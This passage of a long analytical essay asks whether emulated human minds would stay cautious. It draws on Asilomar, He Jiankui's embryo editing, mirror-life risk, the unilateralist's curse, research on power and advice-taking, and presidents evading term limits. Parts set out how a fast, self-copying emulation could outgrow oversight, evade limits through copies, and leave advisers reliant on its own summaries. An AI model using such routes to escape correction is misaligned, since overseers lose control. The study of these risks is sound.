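The scientists' motives are harder to judge. Berg later wrote that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" (*Trust in Science*). *Pathogen Security* credits them with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. The historian Luis Campos says the meeting made no progress towards guidelines until lawyers brought up liability (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Some biologists had wanted little caution. At an earlier meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that anyone who believed in controlling cancer should accept some risk, even if a few people died (quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

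Hardly anyone outside science had a say at Asilomar, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. The public debate came anyway in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work continue under extra safeguards. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry get started, so the scientists may have been wrong to fear consulting local residents.

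### He Jiankui goes ahead

Biologists tried to repeat Asilomar when CRISPR, a cheap method of editing genes, made it possible to alter human embryos. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Some of the scientists who had led the earlier pause took part in the debate.

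In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited. To make them resistant to HIV, he had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein the virus uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing sperm. Neither girl received the natural variant known to protect people, and one kept a normal copy of the gene. Nobody knew what else the edits might do. The girls can't reverse them and may pass them on to their children.

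He Jiankui had told several American scientists about his plans, and some urged him to stop. He went ahead anyway, giving their advice a weight of about 0 in the terms of the experiments on advice. None of the scientists warned the public. He had even written ethical principles for embryo editing, and days after the announcement he told a conference in Hong Kong that he felt proud. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

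### Why one group is enough

Hundreds of laboratories could edit embryos by 2018, and nearly all of them held back from starting a pregnancy. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, explain why that may not help. Suppose that 20 groups could each take some harmful step that would affect everybody. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the step is a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

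1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a single group has a 5% chance of making the mistake, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 groups acting separately will make it. A level of caution that is adequate for one group may therefore be far too low when 20 groups can act. Each would have to cut its chance of error to about 0.26% to bring the combined risk back to 5%.

The group that acts tends to be the one that made the largest mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

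Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They describe three ways to follow it. The groups can talk and decide together. If they can't talk, each can correct for the curse privately by asking why nobody else has taken the step. Or each can defer to a procedure such as a majority vote, even when it disagrees with the result. In the example, a majority of the 20 groups would be wrong less than once in a billion times. As with Ines's five advisers, though, that figure holds only if the groups err independently.

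Conformity can also block good ideas. If any one of the 20 groups could veto a useful step and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, the step would fail 64% of the time. The principle therefore applies to vetoes too. A more serious objection is that history doesn't clearly favour the principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who hid runaway slaves, for example, acted alone against the law and much of public opinion.

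He Jiankui's experiment fits the model fairly well, although ambition may have influenced him and the model assumes pure concern for the common good. The case of Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, fits too. Hall gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union and later explained that he had feared an American monopoly. Thousands of people worked on the project, and only a few had to decide as he did for the secret to get out. The bombing of Hiroshima doesn't fit, because one government controlled the weapon and no dissenting scientist could launch it or stop it. The 1974 pause could have failed in the way the model predicts. It probably held because few laboratories had the technique and they depended on the same funders and journals.

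### Mirror bacteria

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, in which every such molecule would have the opposite form. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their targets the same way. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Chemists at Purdue University warned of the danger in 1992, but the warning got little attention.

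In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. The foundation awarded $4 million for such work that year, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). John Glass, a biologist who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist was in the room and that everybody thought the idea was cool.

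Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who had funding from a philanthropic organisation to study biological risks, raised the alarm. In 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took them to ecologists and immunologists, none of whom could reassure him. A growing group then spent months trying to disprove the danger. Kate Adamala, a member of the group who had shared the 2019 grant, is embarrassed that she didn't raise the risk herself.

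This is a problem for the optimists' first premise, that people can tell when a case is new. The biologists in Virginia knew that a mirror cell would be new, which was part of its appeal. They noticed the danger only after someone else pointed it out, as Pollack had done for Berg. The case fits the second premise better, because once they saw the danger, several of them gave up a goal they had held for years.

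In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the danger isn't extraordinary. They made no exception for bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory, because someone could remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away.

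Institutions have responded, mostly without binding rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to set limits. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It acknowledges that stopping such research regardless of who pays for it would take further legislation. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written after a September meeting in Singapore, notes that there is still no binding global ban and that many of the restrictions don't apply to private funding. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to build a mirror bacterium.

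Some scientists doubt the danger. The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington told Ornes that it ranked about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Researchers can safely reduce some of this uncertainty, as the bomb physicists did. For example, they can test whether immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require building anything that could reproduce.

The dispute is sharper over mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu (2025), whose laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, thinks such a ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. He considers limits on this research premature and proposes waiting until someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from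 biological parts. He thinks there would still be time then to make rules before anyone could build a mirror version.

Within about a year of that proposal, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that copies its genome, grows and divides for a few generations. It isn't alive in the usual sense, so people can disagree about whether researchers have reached the checkpoint. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, are sceptical of waiting for such signs. They warn that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

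Both sides can claim to be cautious, since Zhu wants to keep useful research possible and Adamala wants to avoid an irreversible disaster. They agree that the organism itself shouldn't be made, which is an easy choice because it would bring few benefits that chemists can't get in other ways. Mirror life also fits the unilateralist's curse, because one group anywhere could do the damage. Few groups could attempt it now, but the number will grow as the technology gets cheaper.

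### What the record leaves out

These cases are famous because they were dramatic. An experiment that someone quietly decided against usually leaves no record, and neither does a reckless one that happened to do no harm.

The historical record can't include the worst outcomes, because nobody would survive to write about them. Suppose 100 worlds each have a chance to gamble with their own survival. People refuse in half of them and go ahead in the other half, and 40% of those gambles end in extinction, which leaves 80 worlds. Historians in the surviving worlds would find that people had been cautious in 50 of the 80, or 62.5%, when the true share was 50%. In every surviving world, they could also truthfully write that no such gamble had ever ended in extinction. We can therefore learn little about how carefully people treat such risks from the fact that the air didn't catch fire in 1945. We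 can learn more from smaller disasters, such as the one at Bikini, because people survive to record them.

Restraint can also have causes that an emulation wouldn't inherit. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether nuclear fission could be kept under control with certainty. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and by Speer's account Hitler was not pleased that fission might be uncontrollable. By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on a bomb, but Inside Science attributes the decision largely to logistics. The biologists at Asilomar had lawyers and legislators to worry about. No one can make mirror bacteria yet, and developing them would be very expensive. If cost and law were the main reasons for restraint in these cases, a copy of one of these scientists might behave quite differently where neither applied.

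The better evidence about character comes from people who stopped before anyone made them. Berg postponed his experiment years before any rules existed. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, while nearly all his colleagues stayed. The makers of an emulation could look for someone like Berg or Rotblat rather than an average scientist. But an experiment or a job may be easier to give up than power, as rulers who refuse to leave office suggest.

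## Does power make people less cautious?

A lawyer like Ines can't do much harm by herself, because judges can overrule her and clients can leave. An emulated Ines with thousands of copies and control of a power grid would answer to far fewer people. Wei Dai worries about people in roughly that position. He argues that AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up. Their values might then no longer apply to the choices they face, or might produce essentially random answers.

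Dai compares this to a common fault in machine learning. An image classifier can do well on pictures that resemble its training data and fail badly on others. He suspects that people also behave sensibly only within a small range of situations, and that nobody knows where the range ends. Outside it, they might meet temptations that some part of them can't resist, or wrong arguments that they find extremely persuasive. Rivals might also try to change people's values. Dai thinks this would be easier than defending against it, because a manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while the target may have no way to tell manipulation from useful advice. He adds that someone with complicated values and many moral doubts would be at a disadvantage against someone with simple values. Ines's doubts make her careful, but they could also make her easy to manipulate.

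Optimists can reply that human reasoning has coped with cities, money and nuclear physics, none of which existed when human brains evolved. Dai answers that instinct and reasoning, his two safety checks, may both go wrong in the same direction when a person wants a particular answer.

Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes the view that human friendliness is "in large part instrumental". On this view, people are friendly because they need to cooperate with others of similar strength, and they often stop being friendly when they become much stronger. If so, a perfect copy of a friendly person would become unfriendly as it gained power, even if nobody manipulated or edited it.

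Friendliness can't be only a tool for dealing with equals, since people also look after babies and pets. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, describes an experiment by Michel Handgraaf and others in which one person divided money with another. More power made people more selfish, but the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. If friendliness were only such a tool, the powerless should have done worst. However, people treat farm animals much less gently than pets, so powerlessness alone doesn't guarantee kindness.

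### A few minutes of feeling powerful

Most experiments on this subject have participants write for a few minutes about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, instead of giving participants real power. Psychologists call this priming, because the memory is supposed to put people in a powerful or powerless frame of mind.

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Participants also wrote about having power, wrote about lacking it, or listed their recent meals. They then received another person's estimates as advice. Those who had written about having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power and 0.26 for those who had listed meals. The people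 who had written about having power were also more confident, although their original estimates were no better.

See and colleagues had set up the advice in that experiment so that it was always right. In another, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received real advice from other students. Those who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had recalled lacking it. The powerful group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the other group's by $8,748, a difference that was not statistically significant.

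Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, report much larger effects. In one experiment, 199 students guessed people's weight from photographs, and some learned that their adviser was among the top 5% of performers. Students who had recalled having power completely ignored this expert in 56.0% of their judgments, compared with 6.7% for those who had recalled lacking it. The powerful group ignored average advisers about as often as experts. Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people see an expert as a rival. In their last experiment, powerful participants who felt cooperative towards their advisers did give experts more weight.

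These results deserve less trust than those of See and colleagues. In a second experiment by Tost and colleagues, the average weights were 0.14 and 0.63. That gap of about 1.4 standard deviations is surprisingly large for an effect of writing a few sentences, and the coin experiment produced a gap of less than half a standard deviation. A Harvard Business School investigation also found that Francesca Gino had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. The accusations concerned other papers, and Gino maintains her innocence (Poets & Quants, 2025).

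Power may also make people surer of their moral views. Giurge and colleagues cite a study by Scott Wiltermuth and Francis Flynn in which people who recalled having power felt more certain when judging other people's ethical lapses. If power had this effect on an emulation that relied on doubt to know when to be careful, the emulation would lose that warning.

### Power and risk

In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed that power makes people pay attention to rewards and act freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. Anderson and Adam Galinsky applied this idea to risk in 2006. Across five studies, people who felt powerful thought risks were smaller and took more of them. In one study, they said they were more likely to have unprotected sex. Their optimism seemed to explain the difference. Powerful people could therefore dislike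 danger as much as ever and still act less carefully, because they see fewer things as dangerous.

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University, pooled 813 samples with about 270,000 participants and found good support for the 2003 theory. Power was linked more strongly to seeking rewards than to ignoring threats, and it seemed to affect behaviour mostly through emotion. So a powerful person may notice a danger but go ahead anyway because the reward is so appealing.

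But a meta-analysis can't remove a fault that many of its studies share. People who have just written an essay about power may guess what the researchers expect of powerful people and behave accordingly. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 1,630 people. Some did the usual writing task, while others received a little real power, the right to divide five lottery tickets among five strangers. Everyone then rated their own willingness to take risks and did two tasks for money. In one, they pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but might burst.

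Power slightly increased the risks that people said they would take, but had no significant effect in either task with money. More people guessed the hypothesis after the writing task, a form of priming, than after dividing the lottery tickets. This is a serious problem for the earlier research, since over half of the methods in 399 power experiments used priming. But control of five tickets isn't much power, so the result is weak evidence of how power affects presidents.

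The research on kindness is also inconclusive. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 participants, and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helpful behaviour. Annika Scholl and colleagues note that power made people less compassionate in some studies but more sensitive to other people's feelings in others.

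### Power over real people

See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people who were about to start business school, most of whom still had full-time jobs. They rated their own power at work, and an average of about four coworkers rated how well each person took advice. People who reported more power were rated slightly worse at taking advice. Someone at the top of the power scale would score about a quarter of a point lower, on a six-point scale, than someone at the bottom. The link was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how good a leader the coworkers thought the person was.

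*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a meta-analysis of 245 samples, separates how much power people hold from how much they feel they have. Holding power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder. But apart from this feeling, holding power made people more inhibited. This may be because a high position brings responsibility and scrutiny. An emulation that nobody could supervise might feel powerful without facing that scrutiny.

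In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had leaders divide real money between themselves and one or three followers. Some leaders could choose among three ways to divide it, while others had a fourth option that paid the leader more but left the group as a whole worse off. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers and when they had more options. A second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Honest people started out less selfish, but power still made them more selfish.

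Giurge and colleagues used the same design with 177 leaders. The fourth option raised a leader's maximum payout from €13.50 to €18.50 and lowered a follower's minimum from €6.50 to €0.50. Leaders who had this option behaved more selfishly, but perhaps only because they had an opportunity others lacked. Opportunity is a less likely explanation for how leaders answered questions about moral dilemmas, where those with three followers relied less on principles of justice and the common good than those with one.

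These games measure selfishness more directly than caution, but if Ines gives less weight to what happens to her copies, she will see less reason to be careful with them. The games avoided most of the faults of the writing tasks, so they are the best laboratory evidence that power can make people worse. However, they lasted less than a day, and nobody could do anything that mattered much.

### Presidents who won't leave

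Term limits are a test with much higher stakes. A president who reaches the limit must give up great power on a known date, and everyone can see whether it happens. A 2020 survey by Mila Versteeg and colleagues covered 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in power.

None of them simply ignored the constitution. Most often, they tried to amend it. Some adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, while others asked a friendly court to reinterpret the limit or delayed the election. A few installed a successor they hoped to control. Vladimir Putin did this in 2008 with Dmitry Medvedev, who handed the presidency back four years later. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, instead held a referendum that blocked Correa's return.

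About a third of the attempts failed, usually because of widespread public resistance. In 2014, crowds in Burkina Faso burned the parliament building as legislators prepared to let Blaise Compaoré run again, and he resigned after 27 years in power. Courts helped presidents more often than they hindered them. In El Salvador, judges cleared the way for Nayib Bukele to run again in 2024, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. Colombia's constitutional court was an exception. In 2010, it struck down a referendum that could have given Álvaro Uribe a third term.

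Some of the other two-thirds of presidents probably wanted to stay but expected to fail, so we can't conclude that they all showed restraint. The share of presidents who would have left if nothing had stood in their way could be close to two-thirds or far lower, and the survey can't show which.

Personal restraint does sometimes matter. George Washington left office in 1797 after two terms, though no law required it, and no American president served a third term for more than 140 years afterwards. Restraint was only part of the reason, since Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt sought a third term and failed to get one. Uribe's case also involved both restraint and outside limits, because the Colombian court could stop him only if he, or the people he commanded, obeyed it.

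Each president also needed legislators, judges, soldiers or voters to go along, and those people could refuse. An emulation might be able to fill many of these roles with copies of itself. It could also obey a term limit by handing its office to a copy, which would probably be more loyal than Moreno was to Correa. A limit on an emulation's power would therefore have to cover all its copies as well.

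### Did power change them?

Power might make people worse, or it might only let them do what they always wanted to do. People who seek power might also be less restrained than others from the start. The term-limit record fits all three explanations, because presidents are not chosen at random.

Bendahan's experiments assigned power at random, so selfish people seeking it out can't explain the results. The results suggest that power affects even honest people, but they don't fully separate a change of character from a new opportunity. Someone who embezzles only after she gets access to the money may be no less honest than she was before.

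The best evidence that power reveals people's character comes from a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues. They measured moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In one experiment, 102 students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning a prize but risked emptying the pool for everyone. Students who first wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who instead wrote about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power also seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more aware of moral questions. This result favours the optimists' view, but the experiment was small and used the writing task that Khademi and colleagues criticise.

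Sabey similarly says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) that power is "like caffeine" because it brings out what is already there. Helpful people help more and aggressive people become more aggressive. But the theory that his meta-analysis supports predicts that power weakens inhibition. Restraint is a form of inhibition, so power might make a kind and careful person kinder but less careful.

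There is also evidence for self-selection, but it varies by country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll dice in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want a government job. In Denmark, where there is little corruption, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite. Dishonest people seem to be drawn to powerful jobs when those jobs offer opportunities for dishonesty, and an emulation's power might offer many.

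### Whom to copy

If power mainly reveals what people are already like, developers can solve much of the problem by choosing to emulate someone with a strong moral identity and a record of using authority carefully. If people who seek power are the main danger, developers should avoid anyone who is eager to be copied. If power changes nearly everyone, choosing the right person is not enough, and developers also have to limit what the emulation can do. The experiments give some support to each policy, and a developer could follow all three.

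Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, draw on how people have chosen judges, astronauts and the first donors of DNA for sequencing. They want a volunteer aged between 21 and 65 who avoids conflict and cares about the welfare of all people. Researchers on the project and their relatives would be ineligible. Candidates would train for a long period, as astronauts do, which would give them time to change their minds. Feygin and colleagues advise against choosing the volunteer by popular election.

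Some of their criteria may work against caution. They want someone who has been happy for a long time, and they favour people who value achievement, independence and excitement because research links those values to happiness. Their list of human values also includes "conformity", which covers restraining impulses that might harm or upset others, but they don't favour people who value it because it isn't linked to happiness. A person chosen this way might be cheerful, kind and inclined to take risks.

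Asking for volunteers could also attract people who would abuse great power. Suppose one person in ten is untrustworthy in this way, and a screening process passes 90% of trustworthy people and 20% of untrustworthy ones. About 2.4% of those who pass would then be untrustworthy. If untrustworthy people are so keen to volunteer that they make up half of the candidates, the figure rises to about 18% with the same screening.

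Developers can reduce this risk by having a committee invite people who never applied, and treat reluctance as a mild point in their favour. Anyone invited would still have to consent before being copied.

Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person. He argues that more people would want to copy someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, especially with so much at stake and a public debate under way. He also warns about market pressures and accepts that unethical people might have the means to get themselves copied.

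Voters presumably also prefer leaders who are more ethical than they are, and they choose presidents after much public debate. Yet at least a third of the presidents who reached their term limits tried to stay in office. This shows that a public preference for ethical leaders is a weak filter, because the public can choose only among the people who come forward and has to judge them by how they behaved with less power. It doesn't refute Eth, since an average citizen might have done worse in the same office, and many of those elections were not fair.

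The public may not get to choose who is scanned first. Because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned might be those who were already dying and had paid to have their brains preserved. That would select for wealth and a strong wish to go on living, which don't make a person unethical but aren't reasons to expect unusual virtue. Eth's prediction is plausible if a public project carefully chooses one person, but there is little reason to believe it if a private company copies its founder or its customers.

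### More power than any ruler has held

The laboratory studies involve a few euros, and the political record covers people who govern countries. An emulation that could copy itself and outthink everyone around it might have far more power than any president. Nobody can extrapolate from lottery tickets and presidencies to how cautious it would be.

Some differences make the emulation look more dangerous. Every ruler so far has needed other people to collect taxes and carry weapons, and Compaoré lost power because enough people stopped obeying him. Even the most secure dictator ages and eventually dies. An emulation might not need anyone's obedience, and it doesn't age.

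An emulation might also have less to fear from giving up power. Many rulers cling to office because they fear prison or death if they leave, but an emulation could have a saved state kept by someone trustworthy and a guarantee that someone would restart it. If it were much stronger than all its rivals, it would have less reason to fear them, though it might then have little reason to listen to them.

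Dai's worry is partly about speed, so developers could increase an emulation's power in small steps, watching how it behaves before each new one and giving its moral development time to catch up. Washington's countrymen could judge him in a similar way, since he had already given up command of an army before they made him president. But the precaution works only while someone can still take the power back. Once an emulation is too strong for that, its earlier behavior can't show how it will act, because it behaved that way when its power could still be taken away.

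## Whom can an emulation consult when it thinks far faster than people do?

The faster an emulation runs, the harder it is for the emulation to find someone to advise it, and for developers who give it power in small steps to find time to judge each step. The speed ratio is the number of hours an emulation experiences for each hour of ordinary time. At a speed ratio of 1,000, Ines would experience about 42 days while she waited an hour for an email from her ethics board.

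| Time a person takes to reply | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| One hour | 5 hours | 42 days | 114 years |
| One week | 5 weeks | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| Three months | 15 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |

Conversation would be nearly impossible at a ratio of 1,000. If someone spoke to Ines at 150 words a minute, she would hear a new word about every seven minutes. Even if she were cautious enough to sleep on a decision and act the next morning, other people would have only about a minute and a half to object.

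### How fast would emulations run?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects the typical emulation to run 1,000 times faster than a person. He thinks the cost of running one would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. If so, an hour of the emulation's experience would cost about the same at any speed in that range, and running it slowly would save little money on a job that takes a fixed amount of thought.

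*Scales*, a chapter of the book, explains the million-fold speedup. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is at least a million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster than that. Even if a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the emulation could run a million times faster than a brain. Expensive energy or cooling could lower this limit.

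The first emulations would probably be much slower. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing each one's state in 20 bytes would take 3.4 million gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 42,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce that to between 10,000 and 20,000 chips, if the person survived the change. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour.

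More chips wouldn't solve the speed problem. A detailed simulation advances in steps of about 100 microseconds of simulated time, and the chips have to exchange signals after each step. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have only 0.1 microseconds per step, but a message takes about a microsecond to cross the network and come back. On current chips, five times human speed may be close to the practical limit.

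Hanson describes a mature industry with purpose-built hardware, so both estimates could be right. If both are, developers would have a period with a few slow emulations, which could consult people almost normally. Developers could use this period to learn how each emulation behaves, though it might be short if hardware improves quickly.

### Four thousand years to be careful

Speed could also help people be careful. In Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman's example, a project with a four-year lead gets four thousand subjective years to think about safety. Salamon adds that emulations would speed up along with computers, so they would no longer see computers getting faster. They would have more time to understand one generation of AI programs before better hardware made the next one more dangerous.

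Fast emulations would also make William MacAskill's long reflection more practical. At 1,000 times human speed, they could spend the ten thousand years he suggests on moral questions in a decade of ordinary time.

But running an emulation faster speeds up only its thinking. If the planner in the forest example were an emulation thinking a thousand times faster than people do, a survey that takes botanists a year would feel like a thousand-year wait. Ines's question about her copy suits a fast thinker better because it depends more on argument than on surveys. She still can't find out just by thinking whether other people would accept her conclusion.

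One mind probably wouldn't do all the thinking, either. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience, so emulations would have to retire after a few subjective centuries, which is a few months of human time at 1,000 times human speed. A project lasting four thousand subjective years would pass through a dozen or so generations of emulations, each learning from records what the earlier ones had worked out, much as happens in universities. But the later generations would know the reasons for the project's caution only from reading about them.

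### Waiting for slower people

The faster an emulation thinks, the more it loses by deferring to people. When Ines's firm was deciding whether to erase its saved states, even an infallible ethics board was worth consulting only if the loss from waiting was less than 40. Suppose that each month she experiences while waiting adds 1 to that loss. The board then has eight months to answer if she thinks at five times human speed, but only about 29 hours if she thinks at 1,000 times human speed.

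The question may also change before the answer arrives. Suppose Ines asks a court whether she may delete an hour-old copy, and lets the copy run while the judge spends a week on the case. By the time the judge rules, the copy will have lived another nineteen years.

Her advisers would fall behind as well. If Ines writes 1,000 words of notes in each day she experiences, she produces a million words per ordinary day. An adviser who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read only 120,000. The advisers would have to rely on summaries written by Ines herself.

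Space agencies have studied a mild version of this problem, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars. In the Moscow experiment SIRIUS-19, six volunteers lived in sealed chambers for 120 days and simulated a trip to the Moon. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the crew could phone mission control without delay during the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes to arrive. The crew made 320 calls in the first ten days and only 34 in the last ten.

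They had learned their jobs by then, which probably explains much of the drop. But in Mars-500, an earlier and longer simulation, the crew also made more decisions alone, and the two sides grew dissatisfied with their communication and came to mistrust each other. These crews waited at least ten minutes for an answer. At 1,000 times human speed, Ines would wait ten subjective minutes for someone who replied in 0.6 seconds.

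In *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of such studies for NASA and interviewed participants. One crew ignored outdated messages, while mission control had to play "catch up". People also overestimated how well they would handle delays. *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control* reports that controllers had trouble understanding what the crew needed, which made their support less accurate. According to *Living on the edge*, crews often don't notice that they are becoming detached from mission control, and they may resist its advice as a group. An emulation could drift away from its advisers in the same way, without deciding to stop deferring to them.

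Communication delays sometimes helped. In one laboratory study that Karasinski and colleagues describe, teams took longer to repair faults when messages were delayed, but they may have made fewer wrong repairs. In a field study, the support team was calmer with a longer delay than with a five-minute one, apparently because it knew how little it could influence. A long wait may give both sides a reason to think before they write.

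### Years with the same few companions

Fast emulations could keep each other company. Hanson expects them to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the next, so those in the same cluster could talk easily. But small groups cut off from everyone else have their own problems.

In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) followed about a dozen people through a ten-month mission at Concordia, a research station in Antarctica. Loneliness and conflict increased, the team became less cohesive, and people grew more suspicious of one another. By the ninth month, French and Italian members were spending their time mainly with people from their own country. More company did not simply solve these problems, since members also reported more suspicion and conflict at times when they had more contact with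 others.

A study of a dozen people without a comparison group can't show that isolation caused these changes. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* notes that the dark winter may disturb sleep and mood, and that a polar stay can also lead to personal growth. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, reports that longer isolation tends to accompany worse outcomes, but lists the season and a lack of outdoor activity among the other possible causes. An emulation's makers could remove some of these other causes by giving it daylight, open country and good sleep.

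They could also choose someone who copes well. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports large differences among the members of one crew. One man had the highest stress and the worst sleep, and he was the only member who slept less as the mission went on. But the experiment, though unusually long, is a poor guide to Salamon's example of four thousand years, which is about 2,800 times as long.

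### Small risks over long lives

An emulation that stays sane and well-meaning can still make one terrible mistake. Suppose that in each year it experiences, it has a 0.1% chance of a serious lapse, such as permanently erasing minds that had a claim to live. Over fifty years the total risk is about 5%. Over a thousand years it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At a speed ratio of 1,000, an emulation reaches this 63% risk in one ordinary year. Over the four thousand years in Salamon's example, the risk is 98%. To keep the total risk at 5% over a thousand years, the emulation would need a yearly risk of about 0.005%, a twentieth of the original figure.

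This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes. Some supporters of emulation reply that a mind with so much time and ability would get better at foreseeing and preventing its own mistakes. If the yearly risk halved every hundred years, the total risk would stay below about 18% however long the emulation ran. If isolation made the emulation erratic, the total risk would be higher than calculated. Nobody has evidence about which is more likely.

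The harm also depends on what the emulation can do. If it spends a thousand years writing advice for people to check, they may catch a lapse before anyone acts on it, but they may not catch one in time if it spends those years running a power grid.

### A thousand copies of one adviser

Ines could avoid the wait by asking copies of herself. They would think at her speed and understand her work, but they would also tend to make her mistakes. Suppose she has *n* equally reliable advisers, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Averaging their answers is as informative as averaging the answers of

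n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent advisers. Averaging cancels the errors that each adviser makes separately but leaves the errors they share. As the number of advisers grows, the result therefore approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

If r is 0.9, a thousand copies are worth about 1.1 independent judges. If r is 0.2 among different people, a thousand people are worth about 5, and even two are worth about 1.7, more than all the copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that limits of this kind tend to be "remarkably low".

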